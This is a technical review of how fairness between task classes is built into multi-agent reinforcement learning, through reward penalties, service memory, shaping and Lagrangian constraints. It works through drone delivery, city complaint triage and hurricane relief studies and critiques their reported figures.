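La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, returned to penalties on the gap between groups. They started from PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy. Their version, Fair-PPO, leaves the reward at each step alone and subtracts a penalty from the objective that training maximises:

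λ(α|Ḡ₁ − Ḡ₀| + β|V̄₁ − V̄₀|).

The first part compares the two groups' average total rewards in the latest run. The second compares the critic's estimates of each group's future rewards. La Malfa and colleagues added the second part because past rewards alone can be a poor guide early in training or when rewards depend heavily on chance.

One of the two tests examined service fairness in a simulated hospital with 300 patients a day. Three learning agents chose wards for patients, sent escorts to those who needed help moving, and shifted doctors between wards. The penalty applied to the gap between patients with and without impaired mobility. The fairest setting cut the gap in average reward from 6.83 to 5.31, while patients treated per day fell from 106 to 69. The fairness algorithms FEN and SOTO treated more patients (223 and 240) but had larger gaps (11.76 and 9.10).

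These figures don't show that Fair-PPO treated patients more fairly, because an absolute gap tends to shrink when a hospital treats fewer people. A crude correction is to divide each gap by the number of patients treated. This gives 0.077 for Fair-PPO and 0.038 for SOTO, which makes SOTO's gap the smaller one. Chance may also explain part of the drop in patients treated, since PPO without any penalty treated 106 a day in this comparison and 64 in another. The gap also depends on the settings. With α and β both at 0.25, it was 6.98, slightly larger than with no penalty.

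The other test was a berry-growing game in which half the agents could move only every second turn. Under the settings with the smallest gaps, agents spent much of their time ripening bushes for others. FEN had the smallest gap of all, but its agents ate until the bushes ran out and earned far less.

### Help from a central planner

Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by letting a central program work out what is fair. In DISPATCH, Liu and colleagues use one as a teacher. In each training episode, a program that sees the whole map matches robots to tasks one to one so as to maximise

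Σⱼ wⱼ log uⱼ,

where wⱼ is the importance of task j and uⱼ measures how well its robot suits it, reduced for travel distance. This is a version of the Eisenberg–Gale program, which economists use to find market equilibria. Because of the logarithm, improving a match from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth as much as improving another of equal importance from 0.4 to 0.8, so the program avoids leaving any task with a very poor match. Each robot then loses reward in proportion to its distance from its assigned task and earns a bonus on arrival. After training, the robots work without the program.

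With seven robots, Jain's index, computed on each task's utility divided by its importance, was 0.755, compared with 0.758 for the central program and 0.64 for a central matching based only on the robots' skills. With 15 robots, the three scores were 0.717, 0.727 and 0.572.

The fairness term seems to contribute little to these scores. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a simpler reward for having some robot near each task, the index for seven robots fell only to 0.737, though the tasks took about 30% longer. Removing the bonus for discovering new tasks lowered the index by the same amount. The experiments had as many robots as tasks, with one robot assigned to each task, so they measured how evenly the robots spread good service but did not test for starvation.

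GIFF, the framework in which Kumar and Yeoh apply fairness formulas to agents or groups, keeps the central program at work after training and leaves the training itself alone. It starts from agents that have already learned Q-values, which estimate the long-term return from taking an action in a given situation. A central arbitrator would normally choose the feasible combination of actions with the highest total. GIFF adjusts each value first:

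Q′(a) = (1 − β)Q(a) + β(ΔF(a) + δC(a)).

The fairness gain ΔF(a) is the change in a fairness score if the recipient gets Q(a) on top of what it has already received. Suppose the score is the negative of the variance in deliveries, and two districts have had 10 and 4 deliveries. Another delivery to the first district raises the variance from 9 to 12.25, a fairness gain of −3.25, while one to the second lowers it to 6.25, a gain of 2.75. If both deliveries have a Q-value of 1, β is 0.5 and δ is zero, the adjusted values are −1.13 and 1.88, so the delivery to the second district ranks higher.

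The correction C(a) is needed for welfare scores that rise whenever anyone gains, because taking a resource then always raises the fairness score a little, even when the agent taking it already has the most. C(a) compares this gain with the average gain if another eligible agent had taken the resource, and scales the difference by how much the agent prefers a to its worst option.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this with four agents competing for one job over 100 steps, where each handover wasted a step. Without the correction, the first agent never gave up the job. With it, some settings came close to the best fair outcome, in which each agent works 24 steps and the team works 96. Handing over at every opportunity would have given the team only 50 steps of work.

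Two further tests concern the people served. In simulated ridesharing in Manhattan, GIFF balanced total rides and even service across neighbourhoods better than the basic version of Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh's earlier matching bonuses. A variant of those bonuses that never lowered a score did as well for passengers as GIFF's equivalent, but when the weight was high, it made drivers' incomes less equal than no fairness adjustment did. The second test assigned households to four kinds of homelessness support, with 38 ways of grouping the households. For 90% of the groupings, GIFF could cut the Gini coefficient of the groups' risks of becoming homeless again by 60%.

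Kumar and Yeoh also prove that, within a single decision, raising β never lowers the sum of the agents' separate fairness gains. The proof doesn't cover a whole run, where one allocation can affect which tasks appear later.

### Keeping a record of past service

Suppose a drone can reach a class A task or a class B task, but not both. The fairer choice depends on how the fleet has served the two classes so far, which can't be determined from the drone's position and battery level. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state includes everything needed to predict the next state and reward (the Markov property). A reward for fairness over time breaks this assumption unless the state includes a record of past service.

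*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans end with equal totals, but whether they count as fair depends on when the designer judges fairness. The designer could judge it at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or after some event such as each million doses.

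The remedy is to add a memory to the state, such as the number of tasks served in each class, and update it after every action. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough only if the measure of how well each party is doing takes finitely many values and a machine with finite memory can compute its current value as events unfold. A running total over an endless operation does not meet these conditions, though in a run of fixed length the total is bounded.

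Even a finite record can be large. In one of their experiments, a shop hands out one doughnut per step to five customers, who are at the counter only some of the time. After 100 steps, there are nearly 97 million possible combinations of counts, and an agent will see few of them in training. Because the designer knows how the memory updates, their algorithm, FairQCM, can also learn by replaying a real step as if the earlier counts had been different. It achieved higher welfare scores than agents that only stored the counts. It also did best in a simulation of a bank trying to make equal numbers of loans to two groups.

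Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, shrink the record by letting it fade:

Zₜ = γₚZₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where uₜ is what an agent receives at step t and γₚ is between 0 and 1. The record can never exceed u_max/(1 − γₚ), where u_max is the most an agent can receive in one step. Take three agents that can each receive up to one unit per step. Full totals, counted to the nearest unit, need about 1,000 levels per agent after 1,000 steps, or a billion combinations. With γₚ = 0.9, ten levels per agent are enough, which makes 1,000 combinations however long the run. In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with the fading record but failed with the full one as runs grew longer.

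A fading record also gives old neglect little weight. At γₚ = 0.9, service from 44 steps ago counts for about 1% of its original value. This can help when a new district joins the system, because a fleet that tried to equalise full totals would serve only that district until its total matched years of deliveries elsewhere. If the record tracks service rates, the designer would fade both the tasks served and the tasks that arrived.

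Some designs need no extra memory. Islam and Li's controller penalises uneven queues, and it can observe queue lengths, which already reflect past neglect. Xu and colleagues point out that rewards like FEN's depend on history, so the same action in the same situation can earn different amounts at different times. They avoid this by applying their welfare function to expected returns, but a score based on expected returns can't detect the coin-tossing policy from the last section.

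### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add rewards merely to speed up learning, for instance by paying a drone for getting closer to a task. This is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. If the drone loses nothing for moving away again, it can collect the bonus indefinitely by flying back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a safe form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

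F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a run of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the discounted sum of these additions is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In an endless run with bounded potentials, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). This is the same for every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends potential-based rewards to several agents with separate rewards and proves that their Nash equilibria stay the same.

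Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, which is a drawback for fairness in the running example because that policy neglects class B. A designer might reward the fleet whenever Jain's index rises and penalize it whenever the index falls. With the discount factor included, this is a potential-based reward with Φ equal to the index. In an endless operation, the rewards and penalties cancel, and the best policy still serves no B tasks. In a run of fixed length, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains unless the designer sets the final potential to zero, so the fleet is in effect rewarded for the index's final value. Rewarding the level of the index at every step doesn't cancel in this way.

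GIFF's fairness gain is also a difference between two scores, but the arbitrator adds it directly to each decision instead of summing it over a run, so it changes what the agents do. DISPATCH also calls its fairness term "shaping", but the term penalizes robots at every step for their distance from the assigned task rather than for the change in that distance, so it can alter the best policy.

Fading out a fairness bonus during training causes a similar problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a method that gradually reduces the shaping reward so that the original best policy is optimal again by the end. A designer who did this with a fairness term would end up training the agents on the total alone. A fairness term can also fail without being potential-based. The plain gap penalty from the start of this section is not potential-based, but the best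 policy still leaves class B unserved for any λ below 48.

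## Does equitable service follow from a reward designed for it?

When fairness is part of the reward, agents can weigh it against other goals at every decision. Suppose a drone is right beside a stable patient and far from a critical one. A rule that critical patients always come first would send the drone away, even though delivering to the stable patient would take only a moment. With fairness in the reward, the drone can compare the value of each delivery, given the distances, the patients' conditions and how well the fleet has served each class so far.

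A reward also works when the fleet cannot meet the designer's target. In the running example, serving at least 70% of each class would take 42 A tasks and 28 B tasks a day, or 70 in all, but the fleet can serve only 60. A designer who made this target a constraint would have to decide separately what the fleet should do instead. A reward ranks all the policies the fleet can carry out, so there is always a best one.

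*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) raises a related objection to fairness constraints on classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks. Several popular requirements for equal treatment contradict one another, and the designer has to set tolerances to balance fairness against accuracy. The paper proposes minimising a single measure of overall harm instead. This removes the tolerances, but the designer still has to decide how much the worst-off group counts in any such measure.

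Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling the Queue*, a study of building complaints in New York, that equity should be an objective on a par with speed and cost, rather than only a constraint on other goals. The difference matters once a class has reached its floor, because the constraint then provides no incentive to serve that class better, while a welfare function still rewards improvement.

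*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (2019) proves that, for a standard type of classifier, tightening a constraint that requires equality between groups can leave neither group better off. The problem comes from aiming at equality, whether through a constraint or a reward. A reward that penalises the gap between classes can also narrow it by making the better-served class worse off without helping the other, while a constraint that guarantees each class a minimum level of service need not have this effect.

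### Five drones and fifty patients

Calyam and colleagues built CEDA, a learning system for drones that deliver medical supplies after a disaster. They designed its reward so that fair service would emerge without an explicit fairness constraint. Five drones fly over a simulated grid of 100 by 100 cells with obstacles, wind and patches of poor radio signal. Twenty patients are waiting at the start, and up to 30 more appear during the first 400 steps. Patients start as Stable, Urgent or Critical, get worse while they wait, and die if no drone arrives within 220 steps.

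The reward has more than twenty terms, many of them for safety and battery use. These are the ones that bear on who gets served:

| What the reward depends on | Points |
|---|---|
| Delivery, by urgency and time left | 10 × (time left / 300) × current weight (Stable 1, Urgent 2, Critical 3) |
| Any delivery | 12 |
| Progress towards each class's delivery target | 2 per Stable, 4 per Urgent and 6 per Critical delivery |
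| Death of a patient, by initial class | −30 Stable, −37.5 Urgent, −45 Critical |
| Each waiting patient, per step | −0.015 |
| Each cell closer to the nearest waiting patient | 0.5 |
| Even service rates across the classes | 50 × fairness score |
| Critical patients served before Stable ones | 50 × share of pairs in the right order |
| Faster response for Critical than for Stable patients | weight of 100 |

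By the end of training, the drones reached about 92–98% of the patients in every class, and Jain's index of the three service rates was close to 1. Calyam and colleagues then ran the trained policy in 100 new episodes, where the mean response time was 70 steps for Critical patients, 79 for Urgent and 93 for Stable. CEDA therefore passes both parts of the test for prioritised classes, since more urgent patients wait less and no class is neglected.

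The response times are good evidence that the drones learned to prioritize patients by class. In the simulator, the classes don't differ in location or deadline, so a policy that ignored class would produce about the same average wait for all three. The 22-step difference between Critical and Stable patients is also far larger than would be expected by chance over 4,801 deliveries.

### What explains the equal service rates?

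The equal service rates are much weaker evidence about the effect of the fairness terms. Because the simulator assigns classes at random and gives every patient the same deadline, a policy that ignored class would also serve all three at about the same rate. The fleet also had enough capacity to reach 96% of all patients, so it had little need to neglect any class.

A comparison with Nearest-Path, a hand-written rule that matches drones with the closest patients and ignores triage, supports the same conclusion. Calyam and colleagues compared it with CEDA on delivery rate (the share of all patients reached) and triage efficiency (the same share, but with Urgent patients counted double and Critical patients triple). Neither difference was statistically significant in the environment where CEDA had trained. The main text gives no Jain's index for Nearest-Path or the other learning algorithms,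 so readers can't tell whether CEDA's score was unusual. The index also changes little with moderate differences between rates when all the rates are high.

Measuring what the fairness terms contribute would require retraining CEDA without them. In the main text, Calyam and colleagues instead remove inputs from the trained policy. Without information on urgency, the drones reached 32 patients per episode instead of 48. Without information on how much time each patient had left, triage efficiency fell to 0.19. The policy relies on these inputs, but the experiment doesn't show which parts of the reward led it to use them.

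*KISS* (2026) includes the kind of test that CEDA lacks, removing terms from the reward, though it measures fairness between agents. The agents are wireless devices that learn to share a radio channel. When they trained without penalties for delay, total throughput rose, but some devices captured the channel and fairness fell sharply. In light traffic, removing a reward for keeping queues empty raised throughput from about 0.10 to 0.18. With 40 devices, removing that reward also lowered the fairness score from about 0.9 to 0.38.

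Calyam and colleagues also tested CEDA in a harder setting, where the drones could not reach everyone. They ran the trained policy through PX4, a real autopilot program, in a physics simulator where missions take longer. CEDA's delivery rate was 70%, compared with 64% for Nearest-Path and 17% for a rule that always put the most urgent patients first. The 17% rate supports the case against rigid priorities. Drones following that rule presumably spent much of their time crossing the map.

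The main text doesn't break these delivery rates down by class, but triage efficiency gives a rough idea. If the three classes are equally large,

triage efficiency − delivery rate = (Critical service rate − Stable service rate) / 6.

CEDA's triage efficiency was 0.71 and its delivery rate 0.70, so it served Critical patients at a rate about 6 percentage points higher than Stable ones. Because the figures are rounded, the true gap could be anywhere from zero to about twice that. For Nearest-Path, both figures were 0.64, which implies a gap near zero. Neither policy seems to have left a class largely unserved, though at least 30% of patients received no delivery under each. Random assignment of classes could explain the lack of a large gap under both policies.

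### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published results cast doubt on calculations like this one. Calyam and colleagues trained four other algorithms on the same reward. The best of them, MAPPO, has a delivery rate of 0.94 and a triage efficiency of 0.77. By the formula above, its service rate for Stable patients would have to be 102 percentage points higher than its rate for Critical ones, which is impossible. If it missed only Critical patients, its triage efficiency would still be about 0.91. Patients' changing conditions can't explain the discrepancy, because the result would be 0.84 even if every patient reached counted as Stable and every patient missed counted as Critical.

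Another of the four, VDN, has a delivery rate of 0.65 and a triage efficiency of 0.50. If these figures and the printed definition of triage efficiency are both correct, VDN served Stable patients at a rate 90 points higher than Critical ones, which would be a severe failure of a reward designed to protect Critical patients. Given the figures for MAPPO, it is more likely that Calyam and colleagues calculated triage efficiency differently, or that some of the numbers are wrong.

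Calyam and colleagues are also unclear about when the drones receive the fairness reward. They describe it once as a score for the end of an episode and once as a reward at each step. Episodes last 385 steps on average, so nearly 50 points at each step would add up to about 19,000, but the total reward levels off near 1,800. The penalties in a typical late episode are far too small to explain the difference. A single reward at the end would fit better, and it would be worth roughly two deliveries to a drone, since a typical delivery earns about 25 points. Without knowing which version the drones trained on, one can't say how strongly the reward favoured equality.

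Random variation in training may also matter. The 100 test episodes varied the patients and hazards but used a single trained policy. Dehghan and colleagues, whose learned rules accept or refuse tasks from four classes, trained one type of policy from five random starting points. In four runs, the policy starved one class, and Jain's index was 0.50. In the fifth, it served the classes about as evenly as first-come-first-served.

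### Can it pay to let a patient get worse?

CEDA's main delivery reward falls as a patient's time runs out but rises when the patient's condition worsens. If a drone reaches a Stable patient after 20 steps, the patient has 200 steps left and the reward is 10 × (200/300) × 1 = 6.7 points. If the patient becomes Critical at step 88, the reward at that point is 10 × (132/300) × 3 = 13.2 points, so it looks as if a drone could nearly double its reward by waiting.

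Two other features of the reward roughly cancel this. Every delivery earns a fixed bonus of 12 points, which makes the relative difference smaller, and CEDA discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step. Measured from step 20, the two options are worth:

- delivery at step 20: 6.7 + 12 = 18.7
- delivery at step 88: 0.995⁶⁸ × (13.2 + 12) = 0.71 × 25.2 = 17.9

Waiting is therefore slightly worse, even before counting the penalty for each waiting patient and the risk that the patient dies. The example also uses a patient who deteriorates unusually fast. With mid-range settings, a Stable patient becomes Critical at around step 154, when the main reward is 6.6 points, about the same as at step 20. Some Stable patients reach their deadline without becoming Critical.

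A drone that is busy with other patients faces a different choice. Suppose it has two Stable patients to visit, one at step 20 and the other at step 88, and one of them will be Critical by step 88. The bonus and the discounting are now the same in either order. The reward favours the wrong order, because leaving the deteriorating patient until last earns the drone 13.2 points for the second delivery instead of 4.4, a gain of about 6 points after discounting.

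This is hard to exploit because the drones can't observe how fast a patient will deteriorate. Calyam and colleagues acknowledge that the payment may not fall steadily over time, and they use response times to check whether lower-priority patients wait too long. Counting the patients who had become Critical by the time a drone arrived would be a more direct check.

### Complaints about buildings in New York

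CEDA's simulator has a complete list of patients, but city officials know only about the problems people report, so a fairness term based on those reports can be biased. Aldridge and colleagues trained agents to sort complaints to New York's Department of Buildings, for instance about boilers, heating or scaffolds, into categories such as "inspect now", "escalate" and "defer". A single agent handles each type of complaint, so the agents don't work as a team, but the study does concern service fairness because its task classes are complaints from richer and poorer areas.

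The reward is a weighted sum of speed, cost, equity and the retention of housing. In its original form, the equity term is

−|n_high/N_high − n_low/N_low|,

where n is the number of complaints from an area that the agent correctly escalates and N is the number of complaints received. Suppose a richer and a poorer district each have 100 dangerous boilers, and residents report 80 in the richer district but only 40 in the poorer one. If the agent escalates half the complaints from each, the equity term is zero, its best possible value. Yet the agent has escalated 40 of the dangerous boilers in the richer district and only 20 in the poorer one.

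Aldridge and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of complaints by the estimated probability that residents report a problem. In the example, these probabilities are 80% and 40%, so the corrected count is 100 boilers in both districts and the equity term becomes −0.20. The agent can then increase its reward by escalating more complaints from the poorer district.

The difficulty is estimating how readily people report problems, since unreported ones leave no record. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to do this from duplicate reports. The first report shows that a problem exists, and further reports of the same problem show how often people report it:

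reporting rate = number of duplicate reports / total time observed after the first report.

If inspectors see 10 duplicate reports over 50 days, the reporting rate is 0.2 a day, and the first report of a new problem takes five days on average. In data on street trees in New York and on roads and water in Chicago, residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as those in others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

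More duplicates therefore mean that people report more readily. But the formula printed in *Scaling the Queue* reverses this relationship, because it estimates the likelihood of reporting as one minus the share of complaints that are duplicates. If 50 of an area's 100 complaints are duplicates, the formula gives a likelihood of 50% and an estimate of 200 problems, although people reported only 50 separate problems. If only 10 are duplicates, the estimate is 111. The correction would thus inflate the apparent need in areas where people report most readily, which tend to be richer.

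The published results probably don't use the correction, since Aldridge and colleagues call applying the duplicate-report method to the department's records their highest-priority extension. With the equity term, one of their algorithms came close to treating income groups equally but reduced throughput by about 4–7%. Another algorithm, run without the term, narrowed the existing gap but didn't close it. If the results rest on raw complaint counts, poorer areas could still be getting less help for each actual problem.

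Aldridge and colleagues argue against treating equity as a side constraint, relying on Liu and Garg's (2024) *Redesigning Service Level Agreements*, a study of how quickly a city should promise to respond to problems such as potholes and fallen trees. According to Aldridge and colleagues, that work shows that equity requires little loss of efficiency in realistic conditions and that inefficient policies tend to be inequitable as well. This is a good reason to pursue equity, but it doesn't favour a reward over a constraint, because if equal service sacrifices little efficiency, a constraint requiring it would also sacrifice little.

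Aldridge and colleagues also recommend a constraint as a safeguard. They propose that the city's response-time commitments include minimum service rates for poorer areas, so that protection doesn't depend on the agent's reward alone. They worry that an area with few escalations also produces few records of confirmed defects, and that an agent later trained on those records may neglect the area even more. They would also suspend the system whenever the gap in escalation rates between groups exceeded 5 percentage points.

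### Relief supplies after a hurricane

*CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) tested a fairness reward where capacity was scarce. Six relief centres receive perishable supplies at irregular times. Each centre is an agent that decides how much to hand out locally, keep in reserve or send to the other centres. It sees its own stock and demand, but only the previous day's service rates at the others. Because each centre serves its own area, the areas can be treated as task classes.

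All the centres receive the same daily reward:

R = 2q_min − 3E − 4 max(0, 0.60 − Q).

Here q_min is the service rate of the worst-served centre, and Q is the share of total demand that the network meets. E is the service gap, the average distance between the centres' service rates and their mean. The last term penalises the network when it meets less than 60% of demand, so that the centres can't score well by serving everyone equally badly. Above 60%, meeting more of the total demand doesn't directly increase the reward.

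Chowdhury and colleagues trained the policies on simulated disasters, then tested them on a simulation of Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022. They based the disruption in six counties on records of power cuts and applications for aid. They compared the policies with two simple rules under which each centre meets local demand first and then shares any surplus. One rule shares it equally, and the other gives more to centres that fell further short the day before. MAPPO and IPPO are learning algorithms trained on the reward above.

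| Method | Total demand met | Worst-served centre (daily average) | Service gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 73% | 28% | 0.245 |
| Surplus shared equally | 75% | 42% | 0.177 |
| Surplus shared by need | 75% | 35% | 0.203 |
| IPPO | 63% | 36% | 0.145 |
| MAPPO | 69% | 45% | 0.126 |

MAPPO produced the most even service and the best result for the worst-served centre. In Charlotte, the hardest-hit county, it met 55% of demand, up from 35% without sharing. But it met less of the total demand than the centres did without sharing. In Lee County, which had a surplus, the share of demand met fell from 92% to 77%, compared with 86% under the sharing rules.

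Sharing the surplus equally achieved about 80% of MAPPO's improvement for the worst-served centre, needed no training and also raised the total. In the simulated disasters, the worst-served centre's result was 34% with equal sharing and 36% with MAPPO, a difference that was not statistically significant. MAPPO scored higher on the reward in both tests, so its lower total at least partly reflects the priorities that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote into the reward. A relief agency that cared more about the total could choose different weights or use the equal-sharing rule. Chowdhury and colleagues advise managers to set explicit limits on how far a donor's local service may fall, which would add a constraint to the reward.

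### The same reward under different algorithms

The two learning algorithms in the table had the same reward and the same kind of policy network but used different critics during training. MAPPO used a central critic that combined information from all six centres, while IPPO gave each centre a critic that used only local information. IPPO met less of the total demand and did worse for the worst-served centre in both tests, and it also left a wider gap during Hurricane Ian. Equitable service therefore depends on both the reward and how well the training method can coordinate the agents.

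Workload fairness can also depend on the algorithm. *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare* simulated teams of three hospital workers, and MAPPO balanced the work without a fairness term, while IQL and VDN did not. However, an even workload is worth little if the team fails. When all three workers had equal skills, MAPPO's teams completed the chest-compression task in only 15% of test episodes, compared with 85% for VDN's. When chest compressions tired the workers and they had to take turns, MAPPO's success rate rose to 70% and the work stayed balanced.

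The same study then added a fairness penalty, called FairSkillMARL, to the reward:

r = R − λ(αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂),

where R is the ordinary reward, L₁ is the Gini coefficient of the workloads and L₂ measures how poorly tasks match the workers' skills. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty, and α divides it between the two parts. The table shows the difference between the busiest and least busy worker's share of the work, in percentage points, for teams with different specialities.

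| Version of the penalty, as labelled in the study | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload only | 6 | 29 | 25 |
| Workload and skills | 19 | 35 | 31 |

The teams divided the work less evenly with the penalty than without it. But at λ = 0 both versions have the same reward, so the difference between 6 and 19 points there must be due to chance. Each setting had only four training runs, so the penalty may not have made the division less even, though there is no sign that it helped. The teams in these runs also succeeded only about 10% of the time.

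The labels may also be wrong. In the formula, α = 1 penalises only uneven workloads, but the experiments labelled "workload only" set α to 0. If the training followed the formula, those runs penalised only poor matches between workers and tasks, so the agents had no incentive to share the work evenly.

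## How is fairness imposed as a constraint?

With a constraint, the designer states the required outcome, and the training method has to find a policy that achieves it with the smallest loss of value. If the fleet in the running example must serve at least 25% of class B tasks, the best policy serves 50 A tasks and 10 B tasks a day and collects 160 points. A penalty like FairSkillMARL's instead requires the designer to pick a weight and find out only after training how evenly the agents share the work.

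Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) give the main argument for using constraints in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. There is no simple relation between a reward weight and the outcome it produces, so choosing the weights can be as hard as the learning problem. A designer who wants a fleet to serve at least 25% of class B can state that floor directly as a constraint. With weights, the designer might have to train many fleets before one meets the floor, and start again whenever task values change.

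### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Altman set out in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). It has the same form as the average constraint described earlier, but with minimum levels instead of a limit on cost:

maximise V₀(π) subject to Vᵢ(π) ≥ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m.

V₀ is the expected return, and each Vᵢ is an expected total that must reach its threshold cᵢ. Because the model works with totals and a service rate is a ratio, the designer has to rewrite the floor. For a class with floor f, the fleet can count 1 for each task it serves in time and subtract f for each task that arrives. The constraint is then

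E[tasks served] − f × E[tasks arrived] ≥ 0.

With 40 B tasks a day and f = 0.25, serving 10 tasks gives exactly zero.

Small problems of this kind can be solved exactly with a linear program. Any policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the return and the constrained totals are weighted sums of these frequencies, so standard software can find the best ones. The best policy may have to choose actions at random in some states, but *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K long-run average constraints, it never needs to do so in more than K states. In the running example, a drone that can choose either class could take a B task with probability 1/6, which gives class B an average of 10 of the fleet's 60 visits.

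A fleet of drones has far too many joint states for a linear program, so designers use a method that works with neural networks.

### Putting a price on the shortfall

The Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a reward but adjusts the weight automatically. It adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier λᵢ:

L(π, λ) = V₀(π) + Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ(π) − cᵢ).

Training starts with some multiplier, often zero, and improves the policy for the combined reward. The designer's program then measures how far each class is below its floor and changes the multiplier:

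λ ← max(0, λ + η × shortfall).

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. When the class is above its floor, the shortfall is negative, so the multiplier falls. The cycle repeats until the multiplier and the policy converge.

In the running example, λ is an extra payment for each B task. A B task is then worth 1 + λ points, and the fleet switches from serving none to serving all 40 when λ passes 2. Suppose η is 0.06 and the fleet finds the best policy in every round:

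| Round | Multiplier | B tasks served | Shortfall from 10 | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 0 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 40 | −30 | 0.6 |

Rounds 2 to 5 then repeat indefinitely. They average 10 class B tasks, exactly the floor, but none of the four policies serves 10. If the designer stops training after round 4, the fleet serves no class B tasks. A smaller η keeps the multiplier close to 2, but the policy still jumps between 0 and 40.

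The designer could rotate through the four policies, one per day. Class B would then get its 25% on average, which satisfies the constraint, but would get no service on three days out of four. A designer who cares about every day has to include that in the constraint, for instance by limiting the probability that class B's share falls below the floor on a given day.

Real fleets respond less abruptly than this one because some B tasks lie on the way to A tasks. Training also changes the policy only slightly between updates to the multiplier λ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that an algorithm such as PPO needs few code changes. The modified algorithm scores each action by its advantage for the reward minus λ times its advantage for the quantity the constraint limits. Ekpo and colleagues use multipliers for workload fairness in AdaFair-MARL.

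### What the theory guarantees

For any multiplier λ, the maximum value of L is at least as high as the best return a policy can achieve under the constraint. In the running example, this upper bound is 180 − 10λ when λ is below 2 and 100 + 30λ when it is above. The bound is lowest at λ = 2, where it equals 160, the return of the best constrained policy. In many optimisation problems, the lowest bound is higher than the true optimum. The difference is the duality gap, and when it is positive, no multiplier leads to the best solution.

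Paternain and colleagues prove that constrained reinforcement learning has no such gap if rewards are bounded and at least one policy exceeds every floor. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) had established a similar result for problems with countably many states. The proof by Paternain and colleagues relies on the fact that some policy achieves any weighted average of two other policies' return and service totals, which makes the set of achievable outcomes convex.

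*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this result that a constrained problem is fundamentally no harder than an ordinary one, apart from finding the multipliers. However, the theorem concerns the best possible policy for each multiplier, which deep learning only approximates. Paternain and colleagues show that the loss from this approximation is small if the network can closely imitate any policy. But small errors add up over a long run. If the network's action probabilities are off by ε in each state, the long-run frequencies can be off by ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. The result also doesn't ensure that training finds the network's best settings.

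The theorem assumes one decision-maker that sees the full state, but each drone acts separately and sees only part of it. If two drones each toss their own coin to choose between two plans, they will sometimes follow different plans, so the outcome will not be the average of the two. A shared coin toss before each run would solve this but could leave one class without service for the whole run.

The duality gap can reappear when the environment is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and wants the constraint to hold in the worst case. The gap is zero when the range is a single value but can be positive otherwise. A designer who wants a fairness floor to hold under all plausible conditions therefore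 can't rely on Lagrange multipliers to find the best policy.

### Damping the price

Swings like those in the table are a known problem in practice. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, report that multipliers oscillate and overshoot, so agents break the constraint during training. The usual update adds up past shortfalls, so the multiplier keeps rising until service reaches the floor. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current shortfall and another for how fast it is changing, so the multiplier starts to fall while service is still recovering. This reduced the oscillation in simulated safety tasks, but they did not test fairness between classes.

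The designer still has to tune some settings when fairness is a constraint. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a collection of test environments and algorithms, lists the multiplier's starting value, its learning rate and the strength of each of the three terms. Too low a starting value delays the search for safe policies, and too strong a reaction to the current shortfall makes the multiplier oscillate. These settings affect how quickly and smoothly training reaches the fairness floor, whereas a fixed fairness weight also determines the target outcome.

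### Staying within the limit while learning

A fleet that learns during real operations shouldn't have to break the fairness constraint hundreds of times before it learns to satisfy it. *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that, with high probability, never breaks the constraint. The method limits the gap in expected return between demographic groups, and the limit must hold separately for each of several "tasks", which here means different reward functions.

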